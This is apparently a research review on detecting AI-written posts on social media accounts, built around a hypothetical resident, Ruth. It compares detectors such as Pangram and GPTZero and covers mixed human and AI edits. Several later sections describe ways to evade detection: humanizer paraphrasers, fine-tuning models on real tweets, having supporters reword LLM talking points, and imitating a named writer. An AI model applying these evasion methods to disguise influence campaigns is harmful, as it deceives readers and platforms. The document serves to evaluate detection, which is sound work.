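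The figures for short passages need more caution because the samples were small, with only about 160 passages per source. The error rates for news are multiples of one ninth, which implies nine news passages per source, so the 22% of Claude Opus 4's short news items that Pangram missed amounts to two items. Pangram made no errors on short human blog posts, but there were only about 58 of them, so its true false positive rate could be as high as 5%. At least one of the short AI passages was also unusually easy to detect. Claude Sonnet 4's example in the appendix is a polite refusal to write a joke, which hardly any human reviewer or blogger would produce.

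Jabarian and Imas also propose a way to compare detectors whose scores mean different things. The user first sets a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they will tolerate. They then adjust each detector's threshold so that its false positive rate on a relevant set of human texts stays within the cap, and compare how much AI text each detector misses. With a cap of 1%, Pangram missed at most 0.3% of the AI passages from any LLM, GPTZero at most 2.9% and OriginalityAI at most 13.7%. With a cap of 0.5%, GPTZero missed all the AI passages, because it wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and could meet the cap only by flagging nothing.

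A cap on false positives can't be tested properly without enough human text. The strictest cap was 0.01%, but Pangram wrongly flagged one of 1,992 human passages, which is already 0.05%. A cap that holds across a collection made up largely of novels may not hold for posts about slugs. A town council worried about Ruth would do better to calibrate the detector on a few thousand short local posts from before ChatGPT.

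### Frontier models against Pangram

Desai and colleagues ran ten LLMs on 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, including student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and web text. They measured false positives on 9,687 English documents that they trusted to be human-written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of these, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged 0.1%, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 2.15%. Among fully AI-written documents, Pangram caught 96.7%, Carbon 97.3% and Opus 98.6%.

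A general-purpose chatbot is now about as good as the leading specialist detector, at least on long texts. The paper's documents averaged 751 words, nearly four times the length of Ruth's tax posts. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, against $376 for Pangram. One of the paper's co-authors works at Pangram Labs, which also donated credits for the experiments, though the main result hardly favours the company.

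These public benchmarks might have been in the models' training data, so Desai and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. The models matched Pangram's labels on 93% to 98% of the articles and flagged as machine-written 0.5% to 5% of those that Pangram labelled human. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so some of these additional flags may be correct.

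Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before LLMs as proof that a text was human, which is a risk when checking old accounts. When it used that argument on texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. Changing every year to 2026 in a set of dated documents altered very few verdicts, so the model may mostly have cited dates to justify judgements it would have made anyway. Removing the dates from Ruth's posts has no downside.

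A frontier model can also guess which company's LLM wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for only 35% of those from the other eight. It almost never identified the exact model if that model came out in 2026. An investigator could use the lab's name to find the company that might hold records of the account's prompts, but the guess can be wrong. For example, the strongest detectors attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, to Claude.

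### How accuracy ages

A detector learns patterns in text from the LLMs available when it was trained. The free detector that flagged so many of Jabarian and Imas's human-written passages as machine-written was trained on text from GPT-2, released in 2019.

Nakajima and Mizuno measured the effect of newer models directly. They had 23 LLM versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 pre-ChatGPT abstracts from a scientific journal. At a 1% false positive rate, classifiers trained on the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites.

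Classifiers trained only on a company's earlier models usually detected more than 85% of the rewrites by a newer one. They did badly on two releases, detecting 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. A classifier trained only on GPT-4 detected at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version.

The failures were more closely related to vocabulary than to age. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two versions whose mix of words differed most from their nearest predecessor's. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest versions also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. An operator who keeps using an old model may therefore evade a detector trained only on newer ones.

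Trying to cover every version at once can lead to false alarms or missed rewrites. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised classifiers and flagged any abstract that triggered at least one, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all the versions wrongly flagged 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Like the single classifier, Pangram keeps false positives low but misses more machine-written text, and its trade-off is stricter. Version 3.3.2 wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. But it labelled 26.5% of the LLM-rewritten abstracts in social science as fully human, along with 31.4% in physics-type subjects, 33.4% in biology and 45.2% in health. The miss rate varied much more by LLM than by field. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

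This seems to conflict with the near-perfect scores from Desai and colleagues. The difference is partly due to the version, since Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2, which the company retired on 30 September 2026, and Desai and colleagues tested 4.1. It is also partly due to the task, since Nakajima and Mizuno had LLMs rework a human abstract while keeping its content. Desai and colleagues excluded such texts from Pangram's score because the company and the benchmarks disagree about when partly assisted text counts as AI. Ruth's case could resemble either study, depending on whether she asks an LLM to write an argument from scratch or gives it a draft to rework.

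### When two detectors disagree

Checking one detector's results with another can produce conflicting labels. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. GPTZero's labels matched 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram Labs, think the detectors mostly differ in how they treat articles that mix human and AI passages.

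Agreement between two detectors can also make the second seem more useful than it is. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found that Pangram and GPTZero both scored 100% on 400 curated texts. On 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as AI-run, the detectors agreed on only 82%, and each classified about 30% as human.

Both detectors labelled the same 23 articles human. If LLMs wrote all 105 articles and the detectors made independent mistakes, that overlap would have been about 10. Either the sites also publish human writing, perhaps copied from elsewhere, or the detectors tend to miss the same machine-written articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't check which explanation was right.

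### Human readers and persuasive posts

Readers without a detector have only their own judgement. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people real Reddit discussions next to LLM imitations of the same length and structure, and asked which was human. They chose correctly 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right more often when the imitation came from GPT-4o (66%) than from Llama 3 70B (56%), and longer threads didn't clearly help. The most accurate readers relied mainly on style, and often mentioned that the fake threads lacked sarcasm or humour.

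Both models date from 2024, and the prompt only asked them to behave like Reddit users. The participants also had an advantage over Ruth's readers, because they could compare the two threads and knew that one was fake. Practice may help. Jabarian and Imas cite research finding that people who often use ChatGPT for writing accurately spot AI text, but they point out that relying on such people doesn't scale to the volume of text a platform has to screen.

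It is an open question whether persuasive machine text is harder to recognise as machine-written. The closest evidence is *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik et al., 2026), which had four LLMs judge whether short texts were persuasive, but not who wrote them. The human originals averaged about 72 words and came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit debating forum. When an LLM rewrote them to persuade more subtly, the detection score (F₁, which combines the share of persuasive texts found with the share of flags that were correct) fell by about 20%. When an LLM wrote persuasive text freely from a one-sentence summary, the score rose by about 10%, because the persuasion was more blatant.

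This matters for platforms that look for advocacy first and then check its authorship. Such a filter would probably catch Ruth's daily tax arguments, but it might miss a post about tomato blight that mentions, in its last line, the property tax she now pays on her greenhouse.

### Pooling an account's posts

An account gives an investigator something a single text doesn't, which is repetition. Suppose a detector catches 60% of LLM-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. On one post that is too weak to support an accusation. Over ten posts, the chance of getting at least k flags is

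P(at least k) = sum over j from k to 10 of C(10, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ

where p is the chance of a flag on each post and C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j posts out of ten. Setting p to 0.6 for an LLM account and 0.05 for a human one gives:

| Flags required out of ten | LLM accounts caught | Human accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 40% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
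| 5 | 83.4% | 0.006% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 0.0003% |

Requiring five flags catches 83% of LLM accounts and misidentifies about one human account in 16,000. Adding up the detector's scores would work better than counting flags, because counting ignores how far each post passes the threshold. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, using the total would catch about 98% of LLM accounts at the same false positive rate.

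All of this assumes that mistakes on different posts are independent, and they probably aren't. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier findings that detectors flag non-native English speakers more often, and that the rate changes when a professional has edited the text. A person who writes like an LLM will do so in every post. At the extreme, if the detector always flags the same 5% of human writers and no one else, the rule still misclassifies 5% of human accounts, however many posts are checked.

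The problem remains in milder cases. If a tenth of writers have half their posts flagged and everyone else has none, the average rate per post is still 5%, but the five-flag rule leads to false accusations against 6.2% of human accounts, compared with 5% when judging a single post. If a quarter of writers have a fifth of their posts flagged and everyone else has none, the rate of false accusations is 0.8%, about 130 times the figure in the table.

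False positives can overlap between detectors as well as between posts. Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 classifiers, each with a 1% false positive rate, together flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. They would have flagged about 21% if their errors had been independent, but they often flagged the same abstracts.

Misses also cluster by account, since an operator is likely to write every post with the same LLM. If the detector catches only 20% of that model's text, roughly the share of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts that Pangram caught, the five-flag rule catches about 3% of accounts that use the model for every post. Mixing in human-written posts also defeats the rule. If an LLM wrote three of Ruth's ten posts and she wrote the other seven, the rule would catch her about 1% of the time.

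With an established account, the investigator can partly solve this problem by measuring how often the detector wrongly flags that writer. They can run it on 50 of Ruth's posts from before November 2022, preferably complaints to the council of about the same length as the new ones. If it flags eight of them, her own false positive rate is around 16%, and the chance of at least five flags in ten honest posts rises from 0.006% to 1.3%. An estimate from only 50 posts is rough, and her style may have changed since, but it is a much better guide to Ruth than an average over other people's reviews and novels.

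## Can detectors tell light AI help from AI authorship?

Detectors can't reliably tell light AI help from AI authorship. The low error rates in the last section come mostly from texts that either a person or an LLM wrote alone. The owner of an established account is more likely to mix her words with an LLM's, by having it fix her spelling, rework a draft or add a paragraph. Detectors sometimes give a reworked draft the same label as a text that an LLM wrote from scratch, and researchers disagree about how to measure the difference.

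### What counts as AI-assisted

Suppose Ruth types this:

> My tax bill went up 9 percant an the car park still floods. Cap it at 3 like Hadly did.

An LLM that only corrects the spelling changes three of the 20 words. If Ruth asks for a rewrite, she might get this:

> My property tax has risen 9 percent, yet our car park remains under water. The council should follow Hadley and limit increases to 3 percent.

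The LLM could also leave her draft unchanged, misspellings included, and add a sentence: "Studies show that predictable taxes help families stay in their homes."

Common measures rank the three edits differently (the phrase column is a rough estimate):

| Edit | Words changed or added | AI share | Phrases with no close match in the draft | Whose ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 15% | 0% | Almost none | Ruth's |
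| Rewritten | 76% | 0% | Few | Ruth's |
| Extended | 35% | 35% | About a third | Ruth's and the LLM's |

The AI share is the ratio Dycke and colleagues use. If every reworded phrase counts as "mixed", the rewrite has an AI share of zero. With a threshold of 0.3, only the extended post counts as AI text, although it is the only version that keeps every word Ruth typed.

The phrase column follows Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*. They point out that the extended post has a boundary between Ruth's words and the LLM's, while in the rewrite nobody can say who wrote "remains under water". For texts like the rewrite, they measure how far the result has moved from the draft. One measure converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates the distance between them. The other is the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close equivalent in the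 draft. This second measure ignores cuts, so an edit that only deleted Ruth's complaint about the car park would still score as a perfect match.

Outsiders rarely have the original draft, so Thai and colleagues trained their detector, EditLens, to estimate how much an edited text differs from its draft using the edited text alone. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which based version 3.0 of its commercial detector on this work.

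A single score can still hide what the LLM did. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, split it into two parts:

total editing = share of words edited × average strength of each edit

A word the LLM added has a strength of 1, and a replacement has a lower strength the closer it is in meaning to the original. The extended post scores 0.35 × 1 = 0.35. If the edits in the rewrite have an average strength of 0.47, it scores 0.76 × 0.47, or about 0.36. The two posts get nearly the same score, though the LLM supplied a new argument in only one of them. MixDetect was fairly good at finding which words an LLM had edited. It was much worse at estimating how heavily the LLM had changed a replaced word, and its estimates had a correlation of only 0.38 with the true values.

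AI editing may also be hard to detect with the stylistic features that change-point methods use. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) supports this, although it also found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text.

### Enforcing a rule that allows polishing

Some scientific conferences let peer reviewers use an LLM to polish their prose but not to write the substance of a review. A platform or newspaper might want a similar rule for opinion posts. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors could be used to enforce the peer-review rule.

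Saha and colleagues started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier. Seven LLMs then polished some of these reviews, expanded key points from others, and wrote entirely new reviews of the same papers. The researchers ran Pangram, GPTZero and three free detectors on the resulting collection of 50,156 reviews. The table shows the share labelled "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer LLMs and more varied prompts. Fast-DetectGPT was the best of the free detectors.

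| What the LLM did | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Polished a human review | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Expanded a human's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Wrote the review from the paper | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |

A large conference has over 75,000 reviews. If every reviewer had polished their text within the rules, a detector with a 3% error rate would wrongly label about 2,250 reviews as AI. The error rate depends on which LLM the reviewer used. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished with GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished with Qwen 3, a Chinese open model.

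The commercial detectors also have a "mixed" label, but they apply it very differently. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews human, while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% human and put most of the rest in "mixed". Under a complete ban on LLMs, Pangram would therefore miss about three-quarters of these reviews and GPTZero about a tenth. A "mixed" result on one of Ruth's posts is hard to interpret without knowing which detector gave it.

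LLMs asked to polish a review sometimes added points of their own when the prompt included the paper under review or lacked an instruction to preserve the content, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results AI. If Ruth asks an LLM to "make this better", she may get back an argument she never made. More limited tools seem safer. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of them human, 11 mixed and none AI.

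These were simulations of how people use LLMs, whereas Dycke and colleagues recorded real use. They had 99 people write in an editor that logged every keystroke-level edit, prompt and LLM reply, and kept 362 texts. On average, LLMs supplied about half the words, and the text switched between human and AI writing about 23 times in roughly 460 words. Existing benchmarks rarely contain texts like these. Two of them, DetectRL and Mixset, label every LLM-polished text as AI text, although the LLM supplied less than half of the words in about a third of those texts and none in some.

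The scores depended heavily on how AI use was labeled. Pangram had an F₁ score of 0.93 out of 1 for finding texts that were mostly AI. When Dycke and colleagues instead used a rule that allowed polishing, and tested whether detectors could find the sentences that came from prompts going further, Pangram's score fell to 0.25 and GPTZero's to 0.26. Both detectors analyze only the finished text, but that rule depends on what the writer asked the AI to do.

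### Essays written before ChatGPT

Detectors can wrongly label text "mixed" even when no LLM was involved. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so almost all essays from 2020 to 2022 should be human-written.

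The table shows the share of applicants in those years with at least one flagged essay. The GPTZero "AI" column counts only high-confidence labels, while the last column counts labels at any confidence.

| Year | Pangram: "AI" | Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | GPTZero: "AI" | GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.2% | 6.3% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 0.4% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 2022 | 0.5% | 11.9% | 1.4% | 6.8% |

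Counting "mixed" as AI use multiplied Pangram's false positives by about 20. Some of these labels may be correct, because paraphrasing software was available before ChatGPT, but Isley and colleagues treat them all as errors. Their main results use only the strict labels, by which 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one AI-written essay, in breach of the programme's rules. Under the loosest GPTZero standard, the figure is 76%.

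The figures also help show whether a detector keeps making mistakes on the same writers, a question raised in the last section. In 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed". If those errors had fallen at random, about 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one of their five essays flagged. The actual figure was 11.9%, so the errors clustered only slightly. This is encouraging for pooling an account's posts, although ten posts about property tax probably vary less than five essays on different subjects, so errors on them may cluster more.

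### Editing an LLM's draft into one's own voice

Ruth might instead start from an LLM's draft and edit it until it sounds like her. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They recruited 100 people online and analyzed data from 81 of them. Each participant chose six writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Participants did some unaided. For the others, they supplied a few invented details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and spent at least two minutes editing it to reflect their own style.

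Baumler and colleagues measured style with LUAR, a model that represents each text as a list of numbers and gives similar numbers to texts by the same author. They then compared the edited drafts with each person's unaided writing and with LLM text. The effects are in standard deviations:

- Editing moved the drafts 0.55 closer to the person's own writing.
- It moved them 0.41 further from LLM text.
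- The edited drafts were still 1.43 more similar to LLM text than to the person's own writing.

Each participant's edited drafts were also more like other participants' edited drafts than like their own unaided writing. People edited in individual ways but tended to leave the same traces of the LLM in place. Participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks, which may have made the edited drafts look less like their own writing than they were. People might also edit real wedding vows more carefully than these practice pieces.

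Participants didn't notice the gap. On average, they rated their edited drafts as representative of their style as the texts they wrote alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way. Ruth could therefore sincerely insist that a post sounds like her even though a comparison with her 2019 posts suggests LLM use. Her denial would be poor evidence of how she wrote the post, but it wouldn't show that she was lying.

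### Corrected English and ghost-written advocacy

In August 2026, Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, argued that what mattered was whether the piece made its author's original argument, and that nobody could doubt it was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi et al., 2026) uses the dispute to introduce a detector for who came up with a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. The detector reduces a text to an outline, which removes most of the original wording, and judges the outline.

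By that standard, many texts that Pangram flags have human ideas. After an LLM made minor corrections to a collection of human essays, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% as AI and IdeaLens flagged 0.5%. When an LLM rewrote the essays but kept their content, Pangram flagged 94.3% and IdeaLens 2.6%. Pangram's rate for minor corrections is far above the 3.1% that Saha and colleagues found for polished reviews. But the two studies used different texts and versions of Pangram, and Rajendhran and colleagues reduced Pangram's three labels to two, so some "AI-assisted" essays may have been counted as AI.

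The opposite case, in which people write up AI-generated ideas in their own words, matters more for organised campaigns. Computer science students and faculty wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories. Pangram flagged 8% of them and IdeaLens 68%. The sample is small and contains only fiction, but the result suggests that a lobby group could have an LLM write its talking points, ask supporters like Ruth to reword them, and mostly escape a prose-based detector.

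IdeaLens can't yet settle such cases. It was trained on texts of at least 500 words and performs worse on short ones, so Ruth's 200-word arguments would be a poor fit. It also tends to classify ideas as AI-generated when they overstate the evidence or leave out the costs, which human campaigners often do. Its low false positive rate on older human writing was measured on general web pages, not campaign posts. It also classified Druckenmiller's ideas as AI-generated, but Rajendhran and colleagues say this isn't direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Even if an LLM suggested the ideas, he could have read them and agreed.

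Ruth's neighbour Tomasz, who grew up in Poland, might write his objections to the tax in Polish and have software translate them. Saha and colleagues approximated this by translating human reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese with one tool and back into English with another. Pangram labelled about 1% of the results fully AI in the best case and at least 4.5% in the worst, but none of the originals. Writing directly in English as a second language may be less of a problem, since Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who took English tests.

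A detector could label both Tomasz's translated post and the post a campaign group generated for Ruth as "AI", although Tomasz's argument is entirely his own. His Polish draft would show the difference, but readers see only the finished posts.

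## Does detection survive paraphrasing and imitation of the owner's style?

Detectors often fail on disguised LLM text. Comparing an account's new posts with its owner's old ones works better, at least against chatbots imitating the owner from a few writing samples. The comparison is untested against a model trained on all of the owner's posts, the attack that long-lived accounts make easiest.

An operator can disguise text by running it through a paraphraser, using a model trained on real social media posts, or having a model imitate a particular writer.

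### Paraphrasers and humanizers

A paraphraser rewords a text while trying to keep its meaning, and a humanizer does this to get the text past detectors. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) reviewed 19 of these tools and sorted them into three tiers by the quality of their output. The best kept the original's tone and reading level. The worst added invented citations, strings of question marks and nonsensical sentences. GPT-4o compared texts before and after humanizing and rated the humanized version better 26% of the time for the best tier and 3% for the worst. An operator who humanizes Ruth's posts therefore risks making them read oddly.

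All three researchers work for Pangram Labs. They tested detectors on student essays, at each detector's default threshold:

| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Their own model, without humanized training text | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Their own model, trained on some humanized text | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

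The last row shows a model trained on both human and AI essays that had been run through the better humanizers but kept their original labels, so that it would learn to ignore the effects of humanizing. It caught far more disguised essays, but it also wrongly flagged about 12 times as many human ones. When both versions of the model were set to flag 5% of human essays, the detection rate rose only from 95.7% to 98.3%. Most of the improvement in the table therefore came from the model being more likely to call any essay AI.

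They also trained a humanizer on texts that had fooled their detector, but the detector still caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that a commercial humanizer sharply reduced detection by Pangram and GPTZero. They had Gemini 3 Flash rework 642 published research abstracts or write new ones from the articles, then put the results through the humanizer. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram 3.2 missed 13.5% of the LLM versions before humanizing and 96.6% afterwards. GPTZero's miss rate rose from 38.4% to 96.1%.

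The studies used different kinds of text, and the humanizer may have improved since Pangram trained on its rivals. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning. This matters because a tool can evade a detector by producing writing that nobody would want to publish, and Masrour and colleagues had put the same company's product in their lowest tier.

If the result holds for social media, checking more posts won't help much. A detector that catches 3.4% of humanized posts would flag at least five posts out of ten for only about one in 100,000 accounts that post humanized text. Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that the LLM had only refined. Someone like Ruth, who asks an LLM to tidy up her own argument, could be more likely to get flagged than an operator who humanizes a lobby group's text.

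Paraphrasing can also make text easier to detect, as it did in *Detecting the Machine* (2026) when a small language model lightly rewrote ChatGPT's answers and added its own patterns. A second, heavier rewrite cut one detector's catch rate from 99.5% to 67.5%, but the rewritten texts tended to get uncertain, mid-range scores rather than scores typical of human writing.

Watermarks survive paraphrasing less well. A watermark is a statistical pattern that an LLM's developer builds into its word choices so that software can recognise the output later. Masrour and colleagues tested Google's watermark, SynthID, at a threshold that flagged 5% of unmarked texts. The test recognised 87.6% of watermarked texts before paraphrasing but only 5.4% afterwards, about the same rate as for unmarked texts.

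### Models trained on social media posts

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) studies fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, as a moderately capable influence operation might use it. The researchers fine-tuned four models from OpenAI and Meta on ordinary tweets from 2019, for $26 or less per model. The models then wrote posts taking a side on 11 contested subjects, including Brexit, abortion and climate change. The researchers mixed these posts with an equal number of real tweets from before March 2022, so guessing would be right half the time.

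| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary GPT-4o posts | Accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o posts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on that same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The top row shows the best case for the defender, which is unrealistic because an operator is unlikely to share a private model. Classifiers trained on the output of a closely related fine-tuned model did worse. In one case, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2%, although the two models differed only in the number of tweets they were trained on. Classifiers trained on the ordinary models' posts were right 50% to 56% of the time.

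Emojis, hashtags and posts longer than most people's make ordinary GPT-4o recognizable. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences. Similarly, in a 2025 study of literary prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Pangram flagged 97% of the texts from prompted models but 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

Dawkins and colleagues used models from 2024 and only English posts from X. They expect detectors to do better on platforms with longer posts, and Ruth's 200-word arguments are several times the length of a tweet. Their models also learned from thousands of users, so the generated posts sound like they came from X but not from any particular person. That might be enough for a new account, but Ruth's followers already know how she writes and might notice the difference.

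### Imitating a named writer

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words, written by 99 bloggers, fiction authors and scientists who had published plenty of work before 2022. Three LLMs (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then imitated each writer after reading samples of their work, and wrote a second piece on the same topic from a plain request.

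| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI from a plain request, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI imitating the writer, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of bloggers only, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of scientists only, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Imitation therefore helps LLM text evade detection, but the best detectors still caught about nine in ten imitations, and a higher share of the imitated blog posts, which are the closest match to Ruth's writing. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would cut Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%. The highest miss rate was 48%, for Pangram on Gemini's imitations of scientists, though this is based on only 33 passages. The comparison covered well-known writers, whose work may have been in the LLMs' training data, and did not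 test paraphrasing or manual editing.

Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, found a much larger effect in November. They had Gemini rewrite 991 AI-generated answers to everyday questions, each in the style of one of 55 named writers. The QuillBot detector's median score fell from 100% AI to 0%, and its mean score fell from 67.9% to 11.2%. Of the 699 answers that originally scored at least 50%, 90% scored below 50% after rewriting.

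Detection seemed to depend on which writer was imitated. Every rewrite in the style of Haruki Murakami, George Monbiot and eight others scored 0%. Six writers kept a mean score above 50%, among them the physicist Brian Greene and the journalist Fareed Zakaria, who mostly explain ideas in a measured tone. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the detector classifies that sort of prose as AI-written whoever writes it. If they are right, AI-written posts would be fairly hard to detect when they imitate an account owner who writes casual, first-person complaints.

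Their study has serious limits, most of which they acknowledge. It covers one detector and one rewriting system, and nobody checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The rewrites were about four times as long as the originals. The study didn't test rewriting without imitation, so imitating the named writers may have contributed little to the drop in scores. Some of the drop probably came from copying, since the rewrites that reused the most five-word sequences from the writer's sample averaged 1.5%, against 15.2% for those that reused the fewest. QuillBot was also a weak detector, scoring 269 of the original AI answers below 20% before they were rewritten.

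### Does it sound like her?

Authorship verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts, and it requires no knowledge of AI. A common tool is LUAR, the Reddit-trained style model that Baumler and colleagues used to compare edited drafts with people's unaided writing. An investigator can measure how similar Ruth's tax posts are to her old posts, then compare that with how similar her old posts are to one another and to strangers' posts.

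Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, did this for 50 bloggers with at least 250 posts each. An open LLM, Qwen 3, wrote 1,000 posts on subjects the bloggers had covered. For some it had no information about the blogger. For the rest it had sample posts, a written description of the style, or samples with statistics and contrasting examples from other people. Higher numbers mean more similar writing:

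| Comparison | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| A blogger's posts with the same blogger's other posts | 0.756 |
| Posts by two different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Best imitation with the blogger's real posts | 0.508 |
| LLM with no information about the blogger | 0.484 |

A random other blogger's writing was more like the blogger's than the imitations were. The best method moved the LLM's style only about a tenth of the way from its default to the real person's. The samples did change the LLM's style, since LUAR could distinguish imitations of one blogger from imitations of another quite well, but they didn't make it look human.

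Sawant tested compressed, mid-sized models using blog posts from 1999 to 2004. The LLM wrote from short summaries, which may have made its posts look less like real blogging. A second model, prompted to judge whether two texts could have the same author, answered yes for 36% of imitations by the most convincing method and for only 30% of the bloggers' own posts. An investigator shouldn't simply accept a chatbot's answer about whether Ruth wrote something.

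Newer models also mostly fail to pass as a specific author. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six of them write long reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers. They judged the imitations with LUAR, using the threshold that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed as the reviewer, while Grok 4.1 Fast passed 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5%. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. With each of two sets of instructions, it produced around 700 sentences that exactly matched the samples, whereas the reviewers repeated themselves 58 times across their own reviews.

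Searching an established account's archive for each new sentence is an easy way to check for copying. Gupta and Ishihara, who deliberately picked the most consistent reviewers, also found that people who wrote more consistently were easier to imitate. An account with a distinctive voice may therefore be easier to imitate than its followers assume.

### Where imitations pass

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, found that the outcome depends heavily on the type of writing. They gave six LLMs five samples from each of 400 people, along with a summary of a further text by the same person, and asked for a new version of it. They trained a verifier, which judged real human texts correctly about 88% to 91% of the time, and asked it whether the imitation and the original had the same author. They also ran the imitations through GPTZero. These are the results for GPT-4o:

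| Type of writing | Accepted as the author, with samples | Accepted as the author, without samples | Judged human by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% | 93% | 0.1% |
| Emails | 96% | 85% | 17% |
| Reddit posts | 64% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Blog posts | 19% | 8% | 0.5% |

The verifier nearly always accepted GPT-4o's news articles as the journalist's work, but GPTZero almost never classified them as human. The verifier also accepted 93% of the articles that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the journalist's writing, so its acceptances probably reflect the subject, which the summary had fixed, more than style. It clearly rejected imitations only for blogs. GPTZero classified more of Gemini 2.0 Flash's writing as human (19% to 54%, depending on the type of writing), and the verifier accepted it about as often as GPT-4o's. Giving the LLMs up to ten samples made little difference.

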